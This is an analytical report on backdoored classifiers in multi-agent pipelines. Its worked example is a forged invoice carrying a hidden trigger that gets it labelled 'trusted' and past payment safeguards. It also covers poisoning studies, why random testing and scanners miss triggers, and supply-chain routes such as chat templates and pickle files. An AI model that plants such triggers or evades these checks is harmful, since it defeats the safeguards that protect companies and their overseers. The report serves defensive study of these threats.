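# Poisoned classifiers in agent systems and how a hidden trigger can remove a pipeline's safeguards

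## Classifiers, agents and the claim to be examined

A poisoned classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts most inputs as its users expect but gives an answer chosen by an attacker whenever a secret feature, the trigger, appears in the input. Companies now build software in which language models read documents, plan work and carry it out, and they use small classifiers to decide which documents are safe, which are confidential and which a person should see. This report examines the claim that one poisoned classifier, downloaded from a third party, can remove a whole system's safeguards because other components act on its answer without checking it. A safeguard here is any check that can block or limit an action the system is about to take, or send it for review.

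### The parts of the system

A classifier, such as a spam filter, assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels, often with a score. The model turns a text into numbers and uses them to compute a score for each label. For an invoice, the scores might be 0.91 for "trusted", 0.06 for "ordinary", 0.02 for "sensitive" and 0.01 for "suspicious". Ordinary software then picks the label with the highest score, or accepts a label only if its score is above some threshold, say 0.90. The label usually comes without reasons, so whatever receives it can check only the score.

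An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reads results and takes actions through tools, such as a database search or a mail program. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes a typical agent as one that can plan, keep a memory and use tools, with the language model deciding what the program does next. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) places much of the danger at run time, and less in the finished components, because agents fetch data and call tools while they run. A poisoned classifier that builders download involves both, because someone tampers with it before it is installed and the effect appears at run time, when a triggering input arrives months later.

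By itself, a language model only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and holds its permissions. When an agent "makes a payment", the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the harness either carries it out or rejects it. A false label can therefore move money only if software with permission to do so acts on the label.

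A pipeline connects several agents and models so that the output of one is the input of the next. OWASP describes the multi-agent design as the single-agent design with added messages between agents and, optionally, an agent that coordinates the others. Some builders write every step in program code, while others let the agents decide the next step in conversation. In a tightly coded pipeline, a line of code compares the classifier's label with a list. In a conversational pipeline, the label is one word among many in a prompt, and a language model has to interpret it.

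Having the agents read and judge every document themselves is expensive. OWASP notes that agent systems increasingly use language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because these models are now capable enough and cost less. A classifier that only has to choose among four labels can be far smaller still. It also answers quickly, which matters when every item has to go through it before other work can start. The harness can use the classifier's label to send each item to the right agent with the right tools, and to filter out items that no agent should see.

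Security advice also encourages companies to add models as safeguards. OWASP recommends using another model to check an agent's behaviour in case attackers try to change its goals, and suggests moderation services or another model to guard against manipulated replies. To reduce the load on human reviewers, it proposes automating low-risk decisions and sending only high-risk anomalies to people. A classifier is the obvious tool for separating the two when there are many decisions. But OWASP also lists models among the components through which attackers can compromise an agent's supply chain, so a company that buys a model as a safeguard also exposes itself to a new form of attack.

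Poisoning is tampering with a model's training data or weights (the numbers set during training) so that the model learns something its users do not want. It can happen long before a user has heard of the model.

A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. It is in the model's weights, so reading the program code around the model will not reveal it.

A trigger is a word, phrase, topic or other feature of an input that activates a backdoor. The attacker chooses it before or during training, and it may seem ordinary to a human reader.

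Security reporters also use "backdoor" for malicious program code. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) opens with a "backdoor" in LiteLLM, a package that connects agent software to language models. The tampered release stayed on a public software index for three hours in March 2026 and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. The case shows how fast a bad component can spread among builders of agents, but it involved no trained-in behaviour and no trigger of the kind defined above.

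### A company with 10,000 documents a day

Suppose a company's pipeline handles 10,000 supplier documents a day: invoices, contracts, delivery notes and changes of bank details. An intake agent reads each document and extracts its text. A classifier that the company downloaded from a public hub labels the text "trusted", "ordinary", "sensitive" or "suspicious". A planner then assigns the work to four worker agents, which match invoices with orders, update supplier records, draft replies and prepare payments. The last agent, an executor, is the only one that can send mail and make payments.

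The label determines which safeguards apply to a document. A "trusted" document goes through without human review, and an "ordinary" one goes through after routine checks, such as comparing the bank details with those on file. For a "sensitive" document, the harness blocks outgoing mail until a person approves it. A "suspicious" document goes to the security staff before any worker agent receives it.

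The company wants this because checking a day's documents by hand, at two minutes each, would take about 333 hours, or a full working day for some forty people. The company also knows that the classifier, at an error rate of 1 percent, mislabels 100 documents a day. It accepts these errors because most are harmless and nobody chooses which documents are mislabeled.

A trigger lets an attacker choose which document the classifier mislabels. A supplier, or someone posing as one, who knows the trigger can write it into a forged invoice to have it labelled "trusted". One extra false "trusted" raises the day's errors from 100 to 101, a change too small for anyone to notice in the error statistics. The attacker benefits if the classifier is otherwise accurate, because the company will then rely on it more.

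### The claim in six premises

For the forged invoice to end in a payment by the full route, six things have to be true.

1. A classifier can carry a trigger that tests miss. The model passes the company's trials and still holds a learned response that those trials never set off.
2. Someone adopts such a model. Here the company has to download the poisoned classifier, and not one of the many others on the hub, and put it to work.
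3. The trigger reaches the classifier in use. The attacker has to get a document into the intake, and the trigger has to survive whatever the intake agent does to the text.
4. Something acts on the output, as a verdict or as an instruction. As a verdict, the label opens a gate, a point where software lets an item pass or stops it according to a label or score. As an instruction, the output enters an agent's prompt and the agent follows it as an order. That would be a case of prompt injection, in which a language model wrongly follows text in its data as a command.
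5. Later agents accept the result unchecked. The planner, the workers and the executor all proceed as though someone had already examined the invoice.
6. Nothing outside the models stops the action. No payment limit, no comparison of bank details in ordinary code and no human signature stands between the executor and the bank.

Six premises that each sound plausible can still be unlikely to all hold together. If each had a 90 percent probability, independently of the others, all six would hold only 53 percent of the time; at 50 percent each, they would hold less than 2 percent of the time. Independence is a poor assumption here, though, and it probably makes the attack look less likely to succeed than it is. An attacker who poisoned the classifier can test the forged invoice on a private copy before sending it. A company that leaves the label unchecked at one point may well have left it unchecked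 at others, because the same people designed them.

A harmful outcome does not always require all six premises. If the harness pays automatically when it receives the label "trusted", no later agent has to accept that label, so the premise about unchecked agents is unnecessary. The full claim describes a larger failure, in which a single false answer passes through several agents and disables several safeguards.

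The premises also need different kinds of evidence, so proving one does little to support the others. Researchers can show in a laboratory that a classifier can hold a hidden trigger. Evidence of adoption has to come from what companies download and run. A company can inspect the design of its own pipeline to find out where the classifier's output goes and whether anything outside the models can stop a payment.

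### How security catalogues name the parts

Two security catalogues already name most of these steps, under separate headings. FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, maintains one for financial firms. Its *Multi-Agent Reference Architecture* describes a general multi-agent system and lists 32 threats, 23 controls and 25 capabilities. The architecture is still a draft; the only version FINOS shows is a development build. It draws on a broader FINOS risk framework that is further along, and FINOS (2026) dates version 3 of that framework to October 26, 2026.

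The entry closest to the claim is FINOS's TH21, *Backdoor triggers and safety-mechanism disablement*. It covers attackers who have access to a model's weights and use further training, trigger phrases or other tampering to disable the model's alignment (roughly, its training to refuse harmful requests) and its content moderation. The model then behaves unsafely under conditions the attacker has chosen. FINOS lists three controls for this threat: contracts with suppliers, access rights to data and model files, and governance of the servers that connect agents to tools. None of them involves testing the model itself for triggers.

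TH21 only partly matches the claim. The safeguards in the entry are mainly those of the tampered model itself, such as a chatbot's refusals. In the supplier example, the classifier has no safeguards of its own, but its false label causes other components' checks to fail. The two cases are most similar in content moderation, which builders often assign to a separate classifier.

FINOS also lists poisoned training data (TH06), including triggers that corrupt later decisions "without visible symptoms until a major failure", tampering in the model supply chain (TH20), and the spread of failures from one agent to others that depend on it (TH31). None of the 32 threats describes a classifier whose label other agents follow, so a firm that worked through the list item by item could cover every part of the problem and still miss how the parts combine.

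OWASP's list for agents makes a similar division. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced ten risks, coded ASI01 to ASI10, of which ASI04 covers the supply chain. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) summarises ASI04 in one line as compromised tools, prompts, plugins and agents, and doesn't mention classifiers or any other models. The security company Snyk reads the entry more broadly, and its *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities* includes models and their weights among the third-party components that can arrive already compromised. On that reading, the downloaded classifier falls under ASI04.

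ASI08, cascading failures, covers a later stage, when one component's failure spreads to others that depend on its output. Snyk's *Cascading Failures* distinguishes the category by how the fault spreads, whether it began as a mistaken decision, a poisoned memory entry, a malicious prompt or a corrupted reply from a tool. A false "trusted" label would qualify once the planner and workers relied on it. OWASP's longer threat guide gives an example similar to the supplier one, in which one agent mistakes an anomalous financial transaction for a legitimate one and the agents after it confirm the error and act on it. The guide presents this as an accidental error, with no attacker or trigger, and doesn't name a firm where it happened.

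A catalogue entry records a threat that informed people think is worth guarding against, but it is not evidence that the threat has occurred. The wording of TH21 blurs this distinction. An older FINOS text on the same risk, *Tampering with the foundational model*, described what "could be a possibility" if malicious actors exploited the weights of open models. The draft TH21 entry states without qualification that such tampering disables safeguards, yet it cites no incident that would explain the stronger wording.

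A risk's rank in a list is also a poor guide to how often it occurs. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that, for the 2026 edition of its separate list for language-model applications, OWASP gave practitioners' votes 75 percent of the weight and data from 6,639 recorded incidents 25 percent. Prompt injection ranked first even though the databases hold few incidents of it. OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to block the attack that few successes are recorded. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if the attack were rare or if victims failed to report it.

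Evidence about threats to agent systems is growing. OWASP's 2025 report on agent security catalogued plausible threats, while its 2026 successor, according to Help Net Security, ties nearly every category to published vulnerabilities, vendor advisories or breach reports. But an incident in a relevant category may have little to do with poisoned classifiers. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the risks on the agent list "are not theoretical", and they name an incident for six of the ten. Their supply chain example is an exploit of GitHub's connection to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between agents and tools, rather than a poisoned classifier. They name no incident for cascading failures.

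## What a hidden trigger in a classifier is, and why tests miss it

The company in the example tests the downloaded classifier before relying on it. The first premise is that the classifier can pass those tests and still contain a hidden trigger. Judging that premise requires a definition of a backdoor precise enough to show which odd behaviours count as one.

### A formal definition

Take a document x, and let f(x) be the label that a clean classifier would give it. The attacker chooses a target label y*, in this case "trusted", and a rule T that divides all possible documents in two. T(x) = 1 if the document contains the trigger, and T(x) = 0 if it doesn't. The backdoored classifier g then works as follows:

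- g(x) = y* when T(x) = 1
- g(x) = f(x) when T(x) = 0

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) defines a backdoor in the same form but adds two error rates, because real models only approximate the rule. The first is the share of triggering inputs on which the backdoor fails to fire, and the second is the share of ordinary inputs on which it fires anyway. Both have to be small. A model that answers "trusted" to every input never misses a trigger, but the company would soon notice its errors on ordinary inputs and reject it.

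Two honest training runs on the same data produce models that disagree on some documents, so there is no single clean classifier f to compare g with. The second line of the definition can only mean that g behaves on ordinary documents like a model an honest run could have produced. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) builds its definition on this point. Many different functions reach the same average accuracy, and a backdoor is any procedure by which an adversary picks one of them for its behaviour on chosen inputs. On this view, average performance can never show whether a model has a backdoor.

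### What a backdoor is not

Ordinary errors aren't caused by a hidden trigger. The company's classifier mislabels 100 documents a day, but no one knows in advance which ones, and a forger who repeats a trick with another invoice can't count on the same mistake.

A biased model makes systematic errors, such as marking small foreign suppliers "suspicious" too often. These errors follow a rule, but usually nobody chose it in secret. Testers can find the rule by comparing error rates between groups of suppliers, as long as they know which groups to compare.

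An adversarial example is an input crafted to fool a clean model. It exploits a weakness that was already there, which anyone skilled enough can look for. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) constructs backdoors that can be used only with a secret key, held by the malicious trainer and the trainer's friends. Such a backdoor can exist even where honest training would have produced a model with no adversarial examples. It can also work with a much smaller change to the input. If an input is described by d numbers, naturally occurring adversarial examples need a change of roughly the square root of d, while the planted backdoor needs about d to the power of some small ε. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, those changes are 100 and about 2.5.

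Malicious code in a model file runs when a computer loads the file, before the classifier has labelled anything. The code needs no trigger in a document, and a tool that inspects program code can look for it.

A hidden trigger can also arise by accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a programme on backdoors launched in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It describes "natural Trojans", shortcuts that models pick up from their training data without anyone planting them. A model that has seen cows only on grass, for example, may come to treat grass as evidence of a cow. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can use it much like a planted trigger, with the same effect at the company's gate. A defender who finds one therefore cannot conclude that the model's publisher acted maliciously.

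### Two hard cases for the definition

Suppose the trigger is a common topic, such as building work, which 1 in 20 of the company's documents is about. T(x) = 1 for every one of those documents. This still fits the definition, because the rule is definite and the classifier follows it. But a test on 50,000 documents would include about 2,500 on that topic. If the classifier labeled all of them "trusted", including sensitive contracts, the testers would notice the pattern and probably call it bias.

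The company might miss the backdoor if most of the documents containing the trigger deserved "trusted" anyway. If 98 percent did, the backdoor would cause 50 errors in a test where the company already expects about 500. Whether testing reveals the backdoor therefore depends on how often the trigger occurs in ordinary documents and how often the attacker's label is wrong when it does.

*Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors from language models, calls attacks that respond to a topic or a meaning "triggerless" because no fixed word sets them off. Under the definition above, a topic is also a trigger, since T can be any rule the model can compute. The difference between a fixed phrase and a topic matters in practice because a company can search its documents for a suspicious phrase but not for an unknown topic.

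If an honest supplier happens to use the trigger phrase, the classifier still outputs "trusted", as the definition requires. The attacker chose T with malicious intent, but the rule then runs regardless of anyone's intent. Accidental activation is also a risk for the attacker, because an unexplained "trusted" could lead someone to the phrase. *Lethe* describes an attack that fires only when several separate elements occur together, which makes such accidents much rarer.

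A document may also set off the backdoor without containing the planted trigger. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted backdoors in two chat models of 7 billion parameters and then tried words other than the planted ones. Some of these substitutes also produced harmful answers. A model can therefore learn a broader trigger than its attacker intended, which helps the defence a little because a broader trigger is easier to find by chance.

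### How training creates the shortcut

In training, a program shows the model labelled examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes, without checking why each label is right. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual case for a text classifier, in which the attacker adds examples that contain the trigger and carry the target label, regardless of the rest of the text. A strong link from the trigger to the label then reduces mistakes more easily than a subtler pattern would, so the model learns that link.

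A toy calculation shows how such a shortcut can outweigh the other evidence. Many classifiers add up the evidence for each label and convert the sums into scores with the exponential function. Suppose a forged invoice has a sum of 4 for "suspicious" and 1 for "trusted", and the other two labels are negligible. The score for "suspicious" is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹), or about 0.95. If the trigger adds 8 to the sum for "trusted", the score for "trusted" becomes e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁴), or about 0.99. The invoice still contains everything that made it suspicious, but it now passes a threshold of 0.90 as "trusted", so even a strict threshold doesn't protect against a strong shortcut.

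In a document without the trigger, the link adds nothing to any sum, so the labels don't change. Ordinary training examples also do little to undo the link, because training on examples without the trigger doesn't adjust the trigger's weight. In a real neural network, features share weights, so the trigger is not fully isolated from other features, and further training on clean data may weaken the backdoor.

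The rule also has to be simple enough to learn. Kaneko tried to plant two kinds of secret rule in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The first depended on a single secret position in a list of 16 numbers, and after 10,000 poisoned examples the models applied it to new lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy. The second combined all 16 positions through a secret formula. The models memorised many of their training examples, scoring 82 to 87 percent on them, but did no better than chance on new lists. An attacker wants a trigger that works in new documents, so the model has to learn the rule rather than memorise examples of it.

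### The two measures

Researchers evaluate a backdoored classifier with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which it gives the attacker's label. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) reports both for BERT, a small language model that developers often turn into a classifier, with four kinds of trigger: a rare word, a short sentence, a Biblical style and a fixed sentence structure.

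*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* puts the usual success rate of triggers in text classifiers above 95 percent. Triggers can be less reliable in text generators. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the trigger worked on between 18 and 70 percent of harmful prompts, depending on the model, the attack and the trigger's place in the prompt. For the attack to succeed, a chat model has to write a whole harmful answer rather than output one wrong label.

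The attack success rate is meaningful only when measured on documents whose correct label differs from the one the attacker wants. If the attacker wants "trusted" and 40 of 100 test documents deserve that label, an unpoisoned classifier that makes no mistakes would still show a success rate of 40 percent. More basically, the company can measure clean accuracy by itself, but it can't measure the attack success rate without documents that contain the trigger.

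### From BadNets to 250 documents

Gu and colleagues introduced the attack in 2017 as BadNets, which targeted image classifiers. According to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), Dai and colleagues in 2019 and Kurita and colleagues in 2020 extended it to text classifiers, using inserted words or phrases as triggers. Kurita and colleagues altered the weights of pretrained models directly and reported that the backdoor could survive when a user trained the model further for their own task. Later attacks used a writing style or sentence structure as the trigger. Attacks on text generators followed, for instance to switch off a chatbot's refusals.

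Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data used in pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from web text. That made large models look safer, because even 0.1 percent of their training data is more text than an outsider could plausibly plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. The rest, which all had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set.

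The experiment used a harmless behaviour, in which a poisoned model should produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The team tested this on 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 it succeeded at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest model, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. This fits the account of shortcuts above, in which documents that lack the trigger have little influence on the link between the trigger and the behaviour, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

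The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the attack. The model still behaved normally when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar one, so the rule it learned was more specific to its trigger than the rules Li and colleagues found.

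The study covered only a few narrow behaviours, and its largest model is small compared with the leading systems of 2026. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the full safety training that a commercial model goes through afterwards. In a separate experiment, a trigger switched a model's language from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says in its own account that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safety rules than ones that produce gibberish.

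Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* that a small, roughly constant number of poisoned examples can give a safety classifier a blind spot. The finding concerns an outsider who slips text into someone else's training data. The small number matters to the supplier company when the classifier's publisher is honest and an outsider has contaminated its data, whereas a malicious publisher controls the training and can use as many poisoned examples as it likes.

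### The arithmetic of testing

A company normally tests a classifier on documents drawn at random from its ordinary business. If the trigger occurs in 1 of 10 million such documents, the chance that a test on 50,000 contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.005,

or about 0.5 percent. The chance changes quickly with the rarity of the trigger:

| Trigger occurs by chance in | Chance that 50,000 test documents include it | Test size for a 95 percent chance | Chance arrivals at 10,000 documents a day |
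|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | practically 100% | 59 | 500 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.3% | 30,000 | one a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.9% | 3 million | one in 100 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.5% | 30 million | one in 1,000 days |

To have a 95 percent chance of including the rarest trigger in the table, a test would need more than eight years of the company's documents. Even if the trigger appeared, the testers would see one wrong "trusted" among some 500 ordinary errors and would have to notice that it had a special cause. If the document deserved "trusted" anyway, they would see no error.

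An attacker who writes the trigger into a forged invoice makes T(x) = 1 every time, and with an attack success rate of 95 percent, the invoice gets the label the attacker wants 95 times in 100. Random testing, however, estimates how a classifier behaves on documents that nobody wrote to exploit it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues make the same point with the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier. Spot checks confirm the classifier's accuracy but miss its behaviour on rare inputs, and its maker could sell applicants the small change to their application that guarantees approval.

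Guessing the trigger works no better, because a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion three-word phrases. Testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 850 years, and the trigger might be a writing style rather than a phrase. A defender who has the model's weights can search more cleverly, but mathematicians have shown that in some cases even this search must fail.

### When detection is impossible

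Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues compare an honest training procedure with a malicious one that returns a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can flip the label of any input by altering the input slightly. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the malicious procedure's classifiers from honest ones. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which excludes brute-force search.

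Their first theorem concerns a black-box tester, who can submit inputs and read labels but can't look inside the model. The construction uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The malicious classifier checks whether one part of an input is a valid signature of the rest, and changes the label if it is. To find such an input without the key, a tester would have to forge a signature, and seeing other triggering inputs doesn't make that easier. The theorem applies to every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

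A company that downloads a classifier has its weights, though, and the construction makes no effort to hide the signature checker from someone who reads them. The second theorem covers this white-box tester, who knows the architecture, the weights and the training data. It holds for a much narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer whose first weights are random. One version computes

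h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ),

where the gᵢ are lists of random numbers, the bᵢ are random shifts and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. They look random, but they share a hidden structure related to the key. A cosine changes sign when its angle moves by half a turn, and adding the key to an input moves all the angles by about that much. Every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the label.

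To tell the doctored numbers from genuine ones, a tester would have to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe these problems are so hard that they use them as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple network, which assumes that a different problem is hard.

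The theorems rule out a general test that certifies any model as clean, but neither shows that a text classifier on a public hub contains a backdoor that experts could not find. Such classifiers usually have many layers, and their makers train all of the weights. The paper presents the white-box result as a proof of concept and leaves open whether that backdoor would survive further training. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can also recover the key.

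Poisoned training data probably leaves more traces. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted this way don't meet their standard, because statistical methods can detect them. Kaneko proves a related limit for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model learns the rule T from those labelled examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn T too. In his experiments with three published attacks, based on sentence structure, style and word statistics, defenders recovered the rule with 80 to 88 percent accuracy, about as well as the attackers had planted it.

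That offers the supplier company limited reassurance, because Kaneko's defender already has labelled examples of the trigger and the company has none. Kaneko also tried to obtain examples with an existing search tool. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings that had to occur together, but with ten strings, most runs failed within the 10,000 examples allowed. His proof also does not cover an attacker who writes a rule directly into the weights, which a malicious publisher could do.

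### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the four researchers who proved the theorems also worked on a response to them in 2024. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the approach in that response to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. In their example, which is similar to that of the supplier company, a tax authority buys a classifier that picks out suspicious returns for human auditors and approves the rest, and the seller keeps a secret way of getting any return approved.

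The method goes back to self-correcting programs of the 1980s. Suppose a program adds two numbers x and y, wrapping round at a limit as a clock does, and gets 15 percent of all sums wrong. The user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The u cancels out, so the answer should still be x + y, but the program never receives x and y together. If an attacker corrupted that particular sum, the corruption no longer matters. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most frequent answer.

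To do the same with a classifier, a defender needs to know how the true labels of different inputs are related. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that removal works when the true labels are close to a linear function, to a polynomial, or to certain simple functions of yes-or-no features, such as shallow decision trees. In the linear case, the defender queries the model at random points on a line through the suspect input and works out that input's label from the model's outputs. The defender has to assume something about the true labels, but the model only needs good average accuracy, which a quick test can confirm.

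The company can't simply apply the method, because whether a supplier's invoice deserves the label "trusted" is unlikely to be a linear function of its text. The results are theoretical and are presented as preliminary evidence, but they show that a backdoor can sometimes be removed even if nobody can detect it.

The 2022 paper had offered, with warnings, the defence of adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. The 2024 paper also rejects this defence. An attacker who controls the model can corrupt its answers for every input near a chosen one, so the average is wrong too.

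### What scanners find

Practical scanners address a narrower problem than the theorems do, looking for the kinds of backdoor that attackers are known to plant. The two main types are weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis compares a model's weights with those of clean models to find statistical oddities. Trigger inversion searches for text that, when added to many different inputs, pushes the model towards the same answer.

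TrojAI tested both types in competitive rounds, first on image classifiers and later on other models, including text classifiers that judge sentiment. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the more successful, especially as models grew, but it takes a lot of computing. Weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when there is a set of clean models to compare them with. This slightly favours the supplier company, whose classifier is small. But a scanner that works for one kind of model often fails on another, and the programme found no certain way to remove a backdoor after detecting it.

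A fixed set of labels gives trigger inversion a clear target. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes a search that takes one label at a time and looks for word sequences that drive inputs towards it, so it would run four times for the supplier classifier. But some words push inputs towards a label because of their ordinary meaning. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested a simple version of trigger inversion on a language model that classified texts as positive or negative, ranking phrases by how strongly they moved the answer. The real trigger ranked 1,892nd, behind phrases with words such as "beautifully". The most extreme score was −0.999 for the poisoned model and −0.997 for a clean one, too close to tell the two apart. Both papers therefore correct for words naturally associated with a label before they look for a trigger.

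When a scanner looks for backdoors in a model's weights, its false alarms depend on what counts as a normal clean model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that flagged every backdoor in its experiments on three families of language models, GPT-2, Qwen and SmolLM2. When the researchers trained clean models at different learning rates, the scanner wrongly flagged 2 of 6. After they rescaled the measurements, it flagged none of the clean models and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. The original error rate was based only on models trained in one way, and the alarm threshold for Qwen was based on a single clean model. A company that downloads one classifier from a stranger rarely knows how the stranger trained it.

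The best-known scanner of 2026, Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack, is for text generators. It relies on the fact that a language model memorises some of its training text. It makes the model produce text, looks for recurring fragments and tests whether any of them works as a trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still raise no false alarm on 13 about 5 percent of the time.

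Scanners of this kind do worse when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 free samples from a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one touched on the subject. This tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the full program. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a test of a released trigger-reconstruction scanner on 18 models poisoned for a whole task, without an explicit trigger. The scanner flagged none of them, and their typical suspicion score was lower than the clean models'.

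The same test included two models that obeyed an explicit trigger every time, and the scanner extracted nothing from them either. Their training had rewarded them only for the answer and not for reproducing the prompt, so it probably did little to make them memorise the trigger. Every classifier is likewise trained only to output a label, so it generates no text from which such a scanner could extract a trigger. Li and colleagues note that defences designed for a fixed set of labels do not carry over directly to text generators either. For its classifier, the company would need a label-by-label scanner or one that examines weights.

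Even with a good scanner, the company must still judge whether to trust a model. Suppose 1 in 1,000 classifiers on the hub has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88 percent of those while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the clean ones. Fewer than 2 in 100 of the flagged models would actually have a backdoor. A model that passes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of having one, down from 1 in 1,000. That estimate holds only if the model's trigger is of a kind the scanner can find.

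## How a third-party model and its trigger reach an agent system

A classifier with a hidden trigger can do harm only if someone at the company downloads it from a hub and uses it, and a document with the trigger then reaches it. These two conditions are the second and third premises. Most of the evidence on them comes from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models.

### What a download contains

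A downloaded model is a bundle of files, or one file with several parts. An attacker can tamper with one part and leave the others unchanged.

| Part | What it is for | What tampering with it alone could do | When the effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn a text into scores | Plant a learned trigger | When a triggering document arrives |
| Loading code | Builds the model in the computer's memory | Steal passwords or give an outsider control of the computer | When someone installs or loads the model |
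| Label names | Match each score to a word such as "trusted" | Swap two labels | On every document with those labels |
| Tokenizer settings | Split text into numbered pieces and turn numbers back into text | Change what the model receives or what its output looks like | When an affected piece occurs |
| Chat template | Arranges text in the format a chat model expects | Add a hidden instruction to the prompt | On every call, or only when a trigger appears |
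| Description and instructions | Tell people what the model does and how to start it | Persuade someone to run a harmful program | Before the model runs |

Swapping the label names "trusted" and "suspicious" would let every suspicious document pass the gate, but the company's first test would expose the fault. Tokenizer settings allow subtler changes. *Tokenzier backdoor*, a proof of concept that an individual posted on Hugging Face, used these settings to alter the start of a language model's output without changing the weights.

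A chat template is a small program that marks which text comes from the operator, the user and the model. Small classifiers such as BERT usually have none. But if a company uses a small chat model as its classifier, by asking it to answer with one of four labels, the template runs on every document. In GGUF, a popular format for running language models on ordinary computers, the template is stored in the same file as the weights. According to Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, these templates can include instructions for using tools and fixed openings for the model's replies.

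### What a weights-only format prevents

Most model software uses Python. Python's usual format for saving objects, pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python runs these instructions when it loads the file. An attacker can add their own instructions to the file. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) compared 15 formats and rated pickle and its relatives as vulnerable to such code. They rated Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed to store only weights, as safe because its loader accepts only numerical data.

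A learned backdoor is part of the model's weights, so Safetensors stores it too. Converting a poisoned classifier from pickle to Safetensors would remove any code hidden in the old file, but the trigger would still work.

The software that reads a safe format can also have flaws. Zhao and colleagues knew of no way to inject code into GGUF. But *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw, disclosed by a researcher in May 2024, that made one program for running GGUF models execute arbitrary code placed in a chat template. The program's developers fixed it.

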